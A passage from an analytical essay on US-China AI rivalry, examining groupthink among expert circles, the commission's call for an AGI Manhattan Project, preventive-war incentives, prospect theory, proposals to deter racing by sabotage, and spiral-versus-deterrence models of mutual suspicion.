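Ellsberg's experience suggests that open argument is not enough to keep a small circle of experts from misleading itself. In the late 1950s he joined RAND, where analysts were trying to prevent the surprise attack that the supposed missile gap seemed to invite. At his first meeting, the strategist Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong," and Ellsberg was delighted to find people who argued so freely. He and another young colleague declined RAND's generous pension plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Yet they all relied on the same secret estimates, and Ellsberg later concluded that they had been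 working on the wrong problem.

### The commission's call for an AGI Manhattan Project

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put a race to AGI first among the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*. It urged Congress to fund a program like the Manhattan Project, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX" rating, which would give the program first claim on chips, transformers and other supplies.

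The commission had held six hearings with 59 expert witnesses that year and received classified briefings. Its findings on AI put the United States ahead in models, total computing power and advanced chips. They described rapid Chinese progress but offered little support for the idea that China was racing to AGI. According to Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the report's 793 pages mention AGI only in the passages recommending that America race to build it. Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered* found the wording of this recommendation inconsistent with the rest of the report, and tentatively concluded that some of the report's authors had inserted it to test the public's reaction.

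One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024). Obsolete could find no evidence for his claim in the report, and Helberg did not answer its request for comment. Anyone who cites the Reuters story as evidence of China's aims is relying on Helberg's claim, however many other articles repeat it.

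Obsolete also found that the commission had referred to "ChatGPT-3," which never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. These mistakes suggest that no specialist had checked the text closely, though they don't make the proposal wrong. The definition of AGI is a more serious problem. It covers systems "as good as or better than" humans but also requires them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, so Congress could not have used it to tell when the program had succeeded.

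Obsolete's own evidence about China was also limited. It relied partly on a 2017 plan, which is a poor guide to what Beijing wanted in 2024. But it was reasonable to expect the commission to supply the evidence, since it was proposing an enormous program.

Commissioner Michael Kuiken defended the proposal after DeepSeek released R1. He told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for intelligence agencies to discover it was further ahead than expected. That May he said he assumed China's "best is behind the curtain," according to The Washington Times (2025). He also dismissed the fear of starting an arms race, because he thought one was already under way.

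R1 gave Kuiken's argument some support, since Chinese progress had surprised many Americans. That is a good reason to prepare for more surprises, but it doesn't show that Beijing is racing for AGI. Always assuming that China's best work is hidden repeats Team B's mistake of discounting the absence of evidence.

Kuiken estimated the program's cost at $10 billion to $30 billion over several years. Even the higher figure is less than 5 percent of what the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend in 2026 alone. Priority access to scarce supplies would probably have mattered more than the money.

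Hyperdimensional raised the possibility that a race run by governments would favor China, which can build power plants and data centers quickly and could order its companies to pool their chips. The report never addressed this possibility, which should have worried anyone who wanted America to win.

All 12 commissioners approved the report, but they voted on the whole document, so the vote is weak evidence of how many found the AGI proposal convincing. The failure to examine alternatives fits Janis's predictions, but it could also have occurred if the proposal was added late and few members read it carefully. Only a record of the commissioners' discussions could show whether anyone had suppressed doubts. Recruitment may also have contributed, because Congress created the commission to examine the security implications of trade with China, a task likely to attract people who already consider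 China a threat.

### Two networks in Washington

Overlapping groups of people shaped President Biden's policy on Chinese AI. Transformer reports that WIRED traced the key work on the 2022 chip controls to several people who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also studied existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI, a federal panel led by Eric Schmidt. In 2021 that panel called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

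Open Philanthropy funded CSET and RAND and supported the Horizon Fellowship, which placed AI specialists in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy's founder and former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025.

An idea can appear to gain support as it circulates among a small group of experts. In a 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic described a strategy in which allied democracies would build AI quickly while restricting their rivals' access to chips. The idea came from a RAND draft. An official who heard it from both RAND and Anthropic might mistake one proposal for two independent recommendations.

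President Trump drew on a different network. Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, and Michael Kratsios a managing director at Scale AI. Vice President JD Vance had worked at an investment firm belonging to Peter Thiel, who gave $15 million to support Vance's Senate campaign. David Sacks had been an executive at PayPal, which Thiel co-founded, and had invested in Palantir. Helberg, the commissioner who said China was racing for AGI, became an under secretary of state.

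These ties don't prove that anyone's judgment is wrong. A foundation worried about AI will naturally fund people who take its dangers seriously, and a president who wants to promote an industry will hire from it. The two networks also disagree in public about how close AGI is and whether to sell chips to China, which is strong evidence that no single closed group controls American policy.

However, both networks describe AI as a contest that the United States must win against China. They may be right. Agreement between opponents is usually better evidence than agreement between friends, but it is much weaker evidence if neither side has its own information about China.

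### Are there similar circles in China?

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission thinks Xi Jinping has left so little room for dissent that hardly anyone could talk him out of a dangerous decision. The commission's job is to look for threats from China, but its description of loyalty tests and purges fits some of Janis's conditions for groupthink.

Advisers who merely obey a leader behave differently from those who share the leader's beliefs. The reanalysis of Janis's cases found that in two of them, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, members had publicly agreed without being convinced. If Chinese officials agree with Xi mainly out of caution, their apparent consensus could change as soon as he changes his mind.

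Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk, talked with investors, officials and researchers in Beijing and Shanghai in 2024 and found no interest in an AI arms race, according to a comment by the writer Gwern reprinted in Obsolete. Hsu heard that nobody wanted to propose spending a billion dollars on one training run without clear support from the top. His account is more persuasive because he had long predicted that China would overtake the West in science. Still, it comes from one visitor's conversations, and his contacts may have known little about secret programs.

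Chinese scientists disagree in public about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute in Beijing, doubts that enlarging language models will be enough. He and the computer scientist Andrew Yao think AGI will need a body that can act in the physical world. This shows that technical debate is possible in China, but it doesn't show that anyone can challenge the leadership's view of the United States.

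### When an expert consensus deserves trust

The Manhattan Project scientists were right that an atomic bomb was possible but wrong about Germany's bomb program. Although they could test their physics, and produced a chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, they had no comparable way to test their beliefs about Hitler's plans.

Researchers at a leading AI company can test its models every day, so their agreement about what AI can do deserves attention. But they may know no more about Beijing's intentions than anyone else who reads the news. Officials can easily defer to them on both subjects, especially because so few people have worked on a frontier model.

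Many of the few experts move among the same laboratories, funders and government offices. Collin Burns, for example, went from Anthropic to CAISI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner went from OpenAI to an investment fund. A government that ignored everyone with such ties would lose much of the available expertise. Instead, it could ask these experts about the technology and get its evidence about China from people who use other sources, such as satellite images, Chinese documents and tests of published models.

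If the United States did start an AGI project, its estimates of China would need the same separation. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a division within such a project to track adversaries' progress. The division's staff might resist evidence that China was not racing, as General Groves's wartime intelligence unit may have done with Germany. An office outside the project would be freer to report that China was not racing.

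Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a formal channel for technical staff to raise safety concerns anonymously through a representative. The project could open that channel to doubts about the race itself. A scientist in Rotblat's position could then pass on what he had learned without risking deportation.

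## Why can a shrinking lead make leaders take more risk?

Leaders who believe a rival is racing may also believe they will soon lose their lead. They may then want to use it while they can, even at considerable risk. This wish to act now because one expects to be weaker later is called preventive motivation. The political scientist Jack Levy, in *Preventive War*, sums up the reasoning as "better now than later." At its most extreme, preventive motivation leads to preventive war.

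A state acting preventively may not expect an attack for years, whereas a state acting preemptively expects one at any moment and wants to strike first. Levy uses the term preventive war only for military force. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, defines preventive attacks on AI more broadly, to include sabotage, cyberattacks and the assassination of researchers.

### Why an early war can make sense

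A state can have a good reason to fight early even if its leaders judge everything correctly. Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in each of two years. Each side loses 20 if they fight, and the winner takes everything from then on. The stronger state has an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only 30 percent next year.

If the stronger state fights now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140. If it waits, its rival can give it at most 100 this year. Next year it could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 from a war, so the rival would have no reason to offer more than 10. Waiting therefore brings at most 110 over the two years.

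Both states would do better with a deal than with a war. The rising state could give up everything this year and promise an even split next year. The declining state would then get 150 instead of the 140 it could expect from a war, and the rising state would get 50 instead of 20. But next year the rising state could break its promise and keep 90, and the declining state would have to accept. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains that both states want such a guarantee but know it would be worthless.

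The incentive to attack depends on the size of the shift. If the declining state still had better than a 60 percent chance of winning next year, a deal could give it more than 140, so it would have no reason to attack. Levy adds that leaders fear a permanent shift more than a temporary one. In the mid-1930s the British government expected Germany's military advantage to be temporary, and Levy considers this expectation the critical reason for its policy of appeasement.

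The political scientist Dale Copeland argues that preventive war is more tempting when two powers stand far above the rest. The declining state then has fewer strong allies to turn to and less reason to fear that a third country will exploit its losses after a war. By most measures AI has two leading powers, so his theory would predict more danger than if five countries were closely matched.

However, Levy can think of no war that preventive motivation alone was sufficient to cause. The United States overtook Britain at the end of the nineteenth century without a war, and it did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop them from getting nuclear weapons.

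### How leaders misjudge windows

Strategists use the term "window" for the period before a state's relative strength declines. A window of opportunity is a fading chance to attack, and a window of vulnerability is a growing danger of being attacked. In *Military Power and the Causes of War*, Stephen Van Evera calls windows "common in perception, rare in reality." According to the MIT summary of his book *Causes of War*, such false beliefs are responsible for many modern wars.

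In the two-year example, a mistake about next year's balance of power is enough to cause a needless war. If the stronger state would have a 70 percent chance of winning next year but believed it would have only 30 percent, it would attack this year even though a peaceful deal was available. American leaders made a milder mistake of this kind around 1980, when they feared a "window of vulnerability" partly because estimates of Soviet missile accuracy were too high.

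Leaders can also correctly see that they are in decline and still choose the wrong remedy. In 1941 trade restrictions were cutting Japan off from resources it badly needed. On September 3 the navy's chief of staff, Osami Nagano, told his colleagues that Japan had a chance of winning if it fought now, but was growing weaker while its enemy grew stronger. He was right about the trend, but the war he favored destroyed the position he wanted to protect.

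Haste makes these mistakes harder to correct. Van Evera points out that states in a hurry cut negotiations short and leave no time for warnings. His example is the Soviet dispute with Finland in 1939, in which the Finns underestimated Moscow's determination.

The claim that real windows are rare is hard to test, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Japan or Germany had waited. Statistical studies are also difficult because, according to *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, they would need to measure what leaders expected, and most data record only the power that states actually had.

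### Why losses encourage gambling

Preventive reasoning assumes that leaders weigh risks consistently. Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed from experiments on choice, suggests that they may gamble more when they think they are losing. People judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some reference point, such as what they have now, and each additional unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version gives an outcome *x* the value

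*v*(*x*) = *x*^0.88 for gains, and *v*(*x*) = −2.25 × (−*x*)^0.88 for losses.

The full theory also adjusts probabilities, which the following example leaves out.

Suppose a state has a lead of 100. It can accept a sure loss of 40, or take a gamble with an even chance of losing 85 or nothing. The gamble might be sabotaging a rival's data centers, which could preserve the whole lead or provoke a ruinous response. On average the gamble loses 42.5, so it is the worse choice.

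A leader who measures from the current lead values the certain loss at −2.25 × 40^0.88 = −57.8. Losing 85 has a value of −112.2, and an even chance of losing it has half that value, −56.1, so this leader prefers the gamble. A leader who measures from zero would see a choice between keeping 60 for certain and an even chance of keeping 15 or 100. The outcomes are the same, but the safe choice looks better to this leader.

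| | Safe choice | Gamble | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average change in the lead** | −40 | −42.5 | Safe choice |
| **Value when counted as losses from 100** | −57.8 | −56.1 | Gamble |
| **Value when counted as gains from zero** | 36.7 | 34.2 | Safe choice |

The exponent causes this reversal. A loss of 85 is more than twice as large as a loss of 40, but it counts as only 1.94 times as bad. The loss weight of 2.25 doesn't contribute to the reversal because it multiplies both options equally.

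The effect is also small. With these numbers, the leader would reject the gamble if the possible loss rose from 85 to 88, at which point it would be 10 percent worse than the safe choice on average. Loss framing could tip a close decision toward sabotage, but by this formula it would not make a leader choose a gamble that was clearly much worse than the safe choice.

### Do real leaders behave this way?

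In the best-known experiment, published in 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants to choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were worded as lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the same options were worded as deaths, only 22 percent preferred the certain one. Lior Sheffer and colleagues later gave decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel, and reported in 2018 that framing strongly affected their choices about risk. In Kertzer's experiments, groups were no better than individuals at resisting the effect.

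This is good evidence that politicians are susceptible too. But the participants answered hypothetical questions, and the experimenters told them the odds. A president considering sabotage would have to guess the odds, hear from advisers who framed the choice differently, and expect the rival to respond.

Levy thinks loss aversion makes preventive war more appealing than the strategist Bernard Brodie supposed. Brodie doubted that politicians would risk everything now for a speculative long-term gain. Politicians also have a selfish reason to wait, because they would face the political consequences of a war themselves but could leave the consequences of delay to their successors.

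Historical cases are weaker evidence than they seem, because historians usually choose the reference point after learning what the leader did. A historian who knows that Japan attacked can say that its leaders compared their prospects with their earlier strength and so saw only losses. If Japan had backed down, the historian could say that its leaders were grateful to keep what was left. Levy himself notes that a leader's attitude to risk is hard to measure even in a single case.

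Japan's decision also fits the non-psychological explanation. Copeland argues that its leaders expected further decline and chose the lesser of two evils, while Levy cites the decision as a good example of risk-taking in the face of loss. To tell the two explanations apart, a historian would need records showing that Japan's leaders chose war even though they expected it, on average, to turn out worse than peace.

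### Why a lead in months looks like a deadline

AI leads are usually stated in months, which makes windows of opportunity seem to open and close quickly. CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 eight months behind. If both countries keep improving at the same pace, America's lead will still be eight months a year from now, but an official could easily take the estimate to mean that the lead will be gone in eight months.

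Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed US models by an average of seven months since 2023. An official who treated seven months as a deadline in 2023 would have seen at least five such deadlines pass by late 2026 without China taking the lead.

A false deadline rules out slow remedies. Congress funds the government a year at a time, so an official who expects the lead to vanish within eight months may think new research programs or power plants will come too late. Export bans, cyberattacks and sabotage are faster. Levy similarly argues that rapid power shifts in general leave less time to build up strength, find allies or seek an accommodation.

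He also suggests that leaders who can't tell how far a rival will rise use the speed of its rise as a clue. In AI this clue is unreliable, as the conflicting first reports on Kimi K3 showed.

A government may still have only a short window to act if AI greatly speeds up AI research, because waiting for its next budget might then be too late. An assessor therefore needs to report whether the lead is shrinking and how fast, because the length of the lead doesn't show either.

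The wording of an estimate can also set the reference point. "We have lost five months of our lead" and "we are still three months ahead" can describe the same facts. An agency could present a decision both ways and check whether officials choose the same policy.

### Can Washington and Beijing both believe they are losing?

Two rivals can each think that time favors the other. In 1870 the Prussian army's chief of staff wanted to fight before French military reforms took effect, while France's war minister wanted to fight before Prussia got better rifles.

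Americans have expressed this fear about AI for years. In May 2023, Alexandr Wang warned that the United States was "in a relatively precarious position" (quoted in a post by Mateusz, written at the research group Convergence Analysis). In 2025, OpenAI told the White House that the American lead was narrowing. But President Trump takes the opposite view in public, insisting that "[w]e are leading China, and all others" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues).

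Chinese statements, such as DeepSeek's estimate of V4's lag and Liang Wenfeng's complaint about the chip embargo, show an awareness of being behind. Neither includes a prediction that China will fall further behind, the expectation that would give Beijing a preventive motive. There is little evidence that Chinese leaders fear a decisive American lead.

Chinese military analysts did pay attention to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at the board game Go. They consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power, according to research cited in *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026). Analysts who make that connection could see a private company's breakthrough as a threat from Washington.

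Both governments could be right that they are losing ground if they are watching different things. Epoch AI expects Huawei to gain on Nvidia in memory but fall further behind in computing power per gigabyte of memory. An American official could cite the first trend to argue that the lead is disappearing, and a Chinese official could cite the second to argue that the gap is widening. They may also be thinking of different dates. Washington could fear that China will catch up next year, and Beijing could fear that American AI will start improving itself the year after.

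### The proposal to deter racing by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using preventive motivation as a deterrent. Their *Superintelligence Strategy* describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), named after mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would derail the project, preferably by covert sabotage or cyberattacks, with missiles only as a last resort. Since every state would expect this, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

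Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, see an appeal in mutual deterrence because both sides slow down, whereas in a race each tries to speed up while slowing the other. But they question how vulnerable a large, state-backed project would be to hackers. If such projects became resistant to cyberattacks and sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

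Research on hidden weapons programs helps explain when MAIM might work. Debs and Monteiro (*Known Unknowns*, 2014) point out that most large, rapid power shifts result from military investments that a state chooses to make. If rivals can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If they can't, the state may be tempted to complete the project in secret, and its rivals may strike without conclusive proof that the project exists.

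A superintelligence project would probably fall somewhere between these cases. Satellites can see a large data center but not what it is computing, and nobody has agreed on a test for AGI. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival project is within months of superintelligence. An alarm detects 90 percent of such projects but also goes off for 10 percent of the others. When it sounds, the chance that the danger is real is

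(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 32 percent.

A government that acted on every alarm would attack a project that was not close to superintelligence about two times in three.

Retaliation in kind might not deter sabotage either. Mueller notes that a state losing the race could gladly accept damage to both sides' projects, because the leader would lose the more valuable one. Some attacks may also be hard to trace. He also questions whether the US government could keep American AI vulnerable to reassure its rivals, since private companies own most of it and have many redundant sites.

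In August 2026 CNAS advised Washington to run a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. An exercise doesn't commit anyone to an attack, and it could show officials how little they know about which targets matter. But if the players were told at the start that China was certain to succeed soon, they would practice only the easier decision. A useful version would give some players a false alarm without telling them it was false. CNAS also recommended putting AGI on the agenda for talks with Beijing, which could give officials an alternative to intervention.

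### Why the case for racing is also a case for attack

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence usually assume that the winner will gain a decisive military advantage and that states understand this. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both assumptions and argue that they make racing extremely dangerous. If China shares these assumptions, it must see a successful American project as a threat to its survival. It might then attack data centers or chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

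Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a racing state to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realize what superintelligence would mean, the project might stay secret, or the rivals might think they could still win. They rule out the first because it contradicts the case for racing, and they think secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale.

Under the remaining possibility, a lead of a few months may alarm the leader, who sees a rival close behind, but it gives the follower hope of winning and therefore less reason to attack. If Washington greatly extended its lead, it might feel safer, but it might also give Beijing a stronger motive for a preventive attack.

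*The Manhattan Trap* doesn't show that a race would lead to war, because it assumes the decisive advantage for the sake of argument. Someone who thinks such an advantage unlikely can reject the conclusion, but then has much less reason to race. Leaders who wrongly believed in the advantage would still face the danger.

Katzke and Futerman think both states would prefer mutual restraint to a race, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. They therefore propose a verified agreement not to build superintelligence. The agreement's success would depend on whether inspectors could tell such a project from ordinary commercial AI, which Katzke and Futerman consider easier than many others do.

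### Reasons to hold back

Even leaders who fear decline may doubt that a strike would work. Levy points out that an attack achieves little if the target can rebuild within a few years. AI developers can copy a trained model and store it elsewhere, so destroying a data center may not destroy the models trained there. Mueller thinks crippling American AI with missiles or bombs would take more than a few small strikes with low casualties.

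A larger attack would risk retaliation by a nuclear power. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop the other from doing something that seems harmless. They also expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they warn that leaders might change their minds if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself. They point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

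A trailing state may also prefer to catch up rather than attack. According to Mueller, Chinese leaders might be content to let Americans reach AGI first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. Attacking American companies would then destroy the work China hoped to exploit. Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, though Japan in 1941 is an important exception.

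Uncertainty also weakens the motive to fight. Patell and Guest observe that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on track to get one, or that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. If a Chinese official thought each of these was 50 percent likely, assuming the ones before it were true, the chance of such a threat would be 12.5 percent. In the two-year example, the declining state would have reason to fight only if it thought the power shift was more than 40 percent likely. A threat to its survival would lower that threshold, so the comparison is only rough. Experts' estimates of the risk of preventive conflict vary widely. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his coauthors at the high end and researchers at RAND at the low end.

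Washington could try to reduce the danger by promising not to use AI to destroy its rivals, but it would face the same problem as the rising state in the two-year example, which would gain 40 by breaking its promise and so would keep it only if the penalty were more than 40. Patell and Guest fear that the gains from a decisive advantage could exceed any ordinary penalty, such as damage to America's reputation. A later president might also have different goals from the one who made the promise.

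Limited pressure can make a rival's promises more credible. *Hedging for Better Bets* uses a mathematical model in which a declining state contains its rival without going to war. Containment reduces what the rival could gain by pretending to cooperate, so the rival's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the declining state knows that its goals conflict with the rival's. Export controls might work in this way if China could expect some relief in return for cooperation, but the model doesn't cover how Chinese leaders interpret the controls.

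Mueller advises the leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military, because an insecure rival may believe the exaggeration. He doubts that the US government could follow this advice on its own. American AI companies speak to a much larger audience, and they attract investment by promising that their technology will change the world.

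## How do hostile readings on two sides reinforce each other?

If Beijing believed the promises of American AI companies and sped up its own work to stay safe, Washington might take this as proof of a race and speed up in turn. Jervis examined such sequences in his 1976 book on misperception. He compared this idea, the spiral model, with a competing explanation of how wars begin that leads to the opposite advice.

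### Firmness or conciliation

MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout on Jervis's chapter, describes a spiral that starts when a state threatens or punishes a rival, expecting this to improve the rival's behavior. The rival wanted only to be safe, but it becomes frightened or angry and arms itself or widens its aims. The first state overlooks its own part in this, decides that its measures were too mild, and takes harsher ones. Two states with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way.

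In the deterrence model, the original mistake is a concession meant to satisfy a rival. The rival concludes that threats work and makes new demands. When the state finally threatens to resist, the rival doesn't believe it and goes too far.

| | The rival wants safety | The rival wants to expand |
|---|---|---|
| **Firmness** | Frightens the rival and may start a spiral | Restrains the rival |
| **Conciliation** | Calms the rival | Invites new demands |

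A government therefore has to decide which kind of rival it faces, and even historians can find this hard to judge afterward. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis noted that overestimates and underestimates of hostility have both led to war. The British politicians who appeased Hitler misread him, but so did their critics, who failed to see that only war would stop him. Before 1914, British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted, and Jervis thought historians still couldn't be sure that the view behind British policy was right.

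According to the MIT handout, concessions are also riskier when they give the rival resources that let it demand more. Advanced chips are such a resource, because a country can use them to build stronger AI. A joint exercise on AI accidents would add much less to a rival's power.

Firmness can fail even against a hostile rival. Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that one side may consider an action a reward when the other intends it as a punishment. A Chinese official who wants the country to make its own chips might welcome an American ban on chip sales to China.

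### Why each side blames the other's character

People tend to explain their own actions by their circumstances and other people's actions by character or intentions. Psychologists call the mistake about others the fundamental attribution error.

In *Hawkish Biases*, Kahneman and Renshon (2009) describe a 1967 experiment in which participants read short essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought of him. Even participants who knew that the writers had not chosen their side based their estimates largely on the essays.

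The tendency to blame an enemy's actions on its character reverses when those actions are welcome. Political activists interviewed in Egypt, Israel, Jordan, Lebanon and Syria attributed their adversaries' hostile acts to character but their friendly ones to circumstances. An American official who thinks this way would take a new Chinese data center as a sign of ambition, and a Chinese offer of talks as a sign that chip controls are hurting China.

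People also overestimate how clearly others can see their intentions. A government that knows it is peaceful may assume its rival knows this too, and so see no innocent reason for the rival to arm. According to the MIT handout, many countries also teach a flattering version of their history, which leaves their citizens unaware of why others might fear them.

Thinking harder doesn't necessarily help. In one study that Kahneman and Renshon cite, people who spent several minutes imagining the motives of other players in a computer game became more suspicious of them. Renshon told Harvard Magazine that one experiment meant to make people more aware of the attribution error had strengthened it.

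### Do these biases favor hawks?

Kahneman and Renshon argue that almost all the biases psychologists had recently discovered favor hawks, the advisers who urge suspicion and force. Besides the attribution error, they discuss overconfidence, a reluctance to make concessions, and the habit of undervaluing an offer because a rival made it. They conclude that a leader who hears from a hawk and a dove will find the hawk more persuasive than the hawk's arguments warrant.

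Some of the evidence comes from a war game in which players managed fictional countries for money. Players who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident, but the effect was statistically significant only among men.

Opinio Juris' *Why Hawks (Almost Always) Win* (2007) reports the journalist Matthew Continetti's objection that doves show the same biases "just as often." In his view, hawks take a rival's hostility at face value and doves do the same with its docility. His objection is good when two countries are not yet enemies. Kahneman and Renshon themselves wish that more politicians in the 1930s had blamed Hitler's character for his actions, instead of excusing them as a reaction to the Treaty of Versailles. But the interviews from the Middle East suggest that once two sides distrust each other, they discount each other's docility. American and Chinese officials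 already distrust each other, so Kahneman and Renshon's argument probably fits them better than Continetti's.

This is still only a hypothesis about governments. Most of the evidence for the biases comes from experiments unrelated to conflict, and Kahneman and Renshon acknowledge that nobody can prove a bias caused any particular decision. A list of biases also can't show how strong their combined effect is.

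### How two peaceful states come to fear each other

Suppose two states want only safety, but each starts out 30 percent sure that the other is hostile. Both then expand their military AI in three successive rounds. Each thinks a peaceful rival would have little reason to do this, so it treats each expansion as twice as likely from a hostile state as from a peaceful one. The odds that the rival is hostile therefore double each round, from 3:7 to 6:7, 12:7 and finally 24:7. Each state wrongly ends up 77 percent sure that the other is hostile.

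They misjudge how a peaceful state behaves when it is afraid. If it would expand its military AI just as a hostile state would, they learn nothing about its intentions from the build-up, and both should still put the chance of hostility at 30 percent. The difference could change their policies, because an official who thinks that provoking a peaceful rival is as harmful as trusting a hostile one should favor conciliation at 30 percent and firmness at 77 percent.

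The political scientist Andrew Kydd showed that some of this fear can be rational. His *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) presents a mathematical model of an arms race in which some peaceful states hold back to show that they are peaceful. A state that builds is then somewhat more likely to be hostile. If hostile states always build and peaceful ones build four times in five, each build-up should multiply the odds that a state is hostile by 1 / 0.8 = 1.25.

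| Chance that the rival is hostile | If build-ups count as twice as likely from a hostile state | If one peaceful state in five holds back each round | If all peaceful states build too |
|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start** | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| **After one round** | 46% | 35% | 30% |
| **After two rounds** | 63% | 40% | 30% |
| **After three rounds** | 77% | 46% | 30% |

A government can also make the opposite mistake. If peaceful states really do build only half as often as hostile ones, 77 percent is the correct estimate, and a government that stays at 30 percent is underestimating the threat.

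### Can a peaceful state prove its intentions?

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd also argued that rational states can escape a spiral by signaling that they are peaceful. A promise isn't enough, because a hostile state would make the same promise. A peaceful state has to take a risk that a hostile state would refuse to take. Reassurance can therefore work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

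To build trust, a concession must be risky enough that a hostile state wouldn't make it just to win trust it could exploit later, but not so risky that a frightened peaceful state wouldn't make it either. Kydd thinks such a concession always exists, however little two states trust each other at first. Pessimists reply that such opportunities are rare in practice and that governments must assume the worst.

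In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's theory on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates. They paired players at random and made each one benign or hostile. Players knew their own type, but only the odds that their partner was benign. Each player chose twice whether to cooperate, and the second choice had these payoffs.

| | Both cooperate | Player betrays a cooperating partner | Both refuse | Player cooperates and the partner refuses |
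|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Benign player earns** | $1.00 | $0.67 | $0.33 | $0 |
| **Hostile player earns** | $0.67 | $1.00 | $0.33 | $0 |

In the first choice, the experimenters varied the risk by multiplying the same payoffs by a number from 0.2 to 2. With the payoffs in the table, a benign player should cooperate only if the partner is more than 50 percent likely to do so. In the earlier example, each state could safely cooperate at the start, when it was 70 percent sure that the other was peaceful. After the spiral, it was only 23 percent sure, so cooperation no longer made sense.

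The results partly support Kydd. Pairs of benign players did best when the first choice involved a moderate risk. At the lowest stakes, benign players made up less than 60 percent of those who cooperated first, compared with nearly 85 percent at the highest. But when the chance that a partner was benign started at only one in three, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. Under Kydd's theory, nearly all of them should have succeeded at the right level of risk.

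The experiment tests the theory well, because the players played for real money under rules that closely matched Kydd's assumptions. It is a weaker guide to how governments behave, since they have long histories with each other and far more to lose. Yoder and Haynes deliberately chose conditions that favored cooperation, so the failures to cooperate are more informative than the successes.

### The American and Chinese measures

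Even the starting point of the US-China sequence is open to dispute. In late 2014, US Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced the "Third Offset," a strategy for keeping a military lead through new technology. Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, describes it as a response to growing Russian and Chinese strength. But many Chinese strategists saw it as an attempt to preserve American superiority, according to *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. Each side can therefore begin the story with the other's actions.

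In July 2017, China's government published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the stated aim of integrating AI with the economy, society and national defense. Many American commentators read it as a top-down plan for geopolitical dominance and called for a national effort in response. They probably exaggerated how centrally Beijing directed Chinese AI. But the plan did call for using AI in military command, so their concern about its military purpose had some basis. The plan also closely resembled two AI reports the White House had issued in 2016, and some analysts thought China had copied them.

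On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department said the Chinese military had used supercomputers to design nuclear weapons and advanced missiles. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said the following April that Washington did not mean to stifle China's economic modernization.

Beijing does not believe such assurances. In a May 2025 white paper that Scobell and He quote, it accused "some countries" of launching trade and technology wars against China. In a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University, 87.5 percent of Chinese respondents said the American goal was to contain China's development. The survey question wasn't specifically about chips, and the government tightly restricts what Chinese people can read about the United States. But someone could interpret the American chip controls this way without being biased.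 Kot quotes the American expert Gregory Allen, who wrote that their purpose was to "choke off China's access to the future of AI."

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote its goal of "global AI dominance." One of the plan's stated reasons was to remove American regulations that might slow companies down, so the language was partly for a domestic audience. But a Chinese reader had little reason to read it that way. The white paper came out two months before the plan, so it isn't evidence of how Beijing read the plan.

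### What Chinese writers on military AI feared

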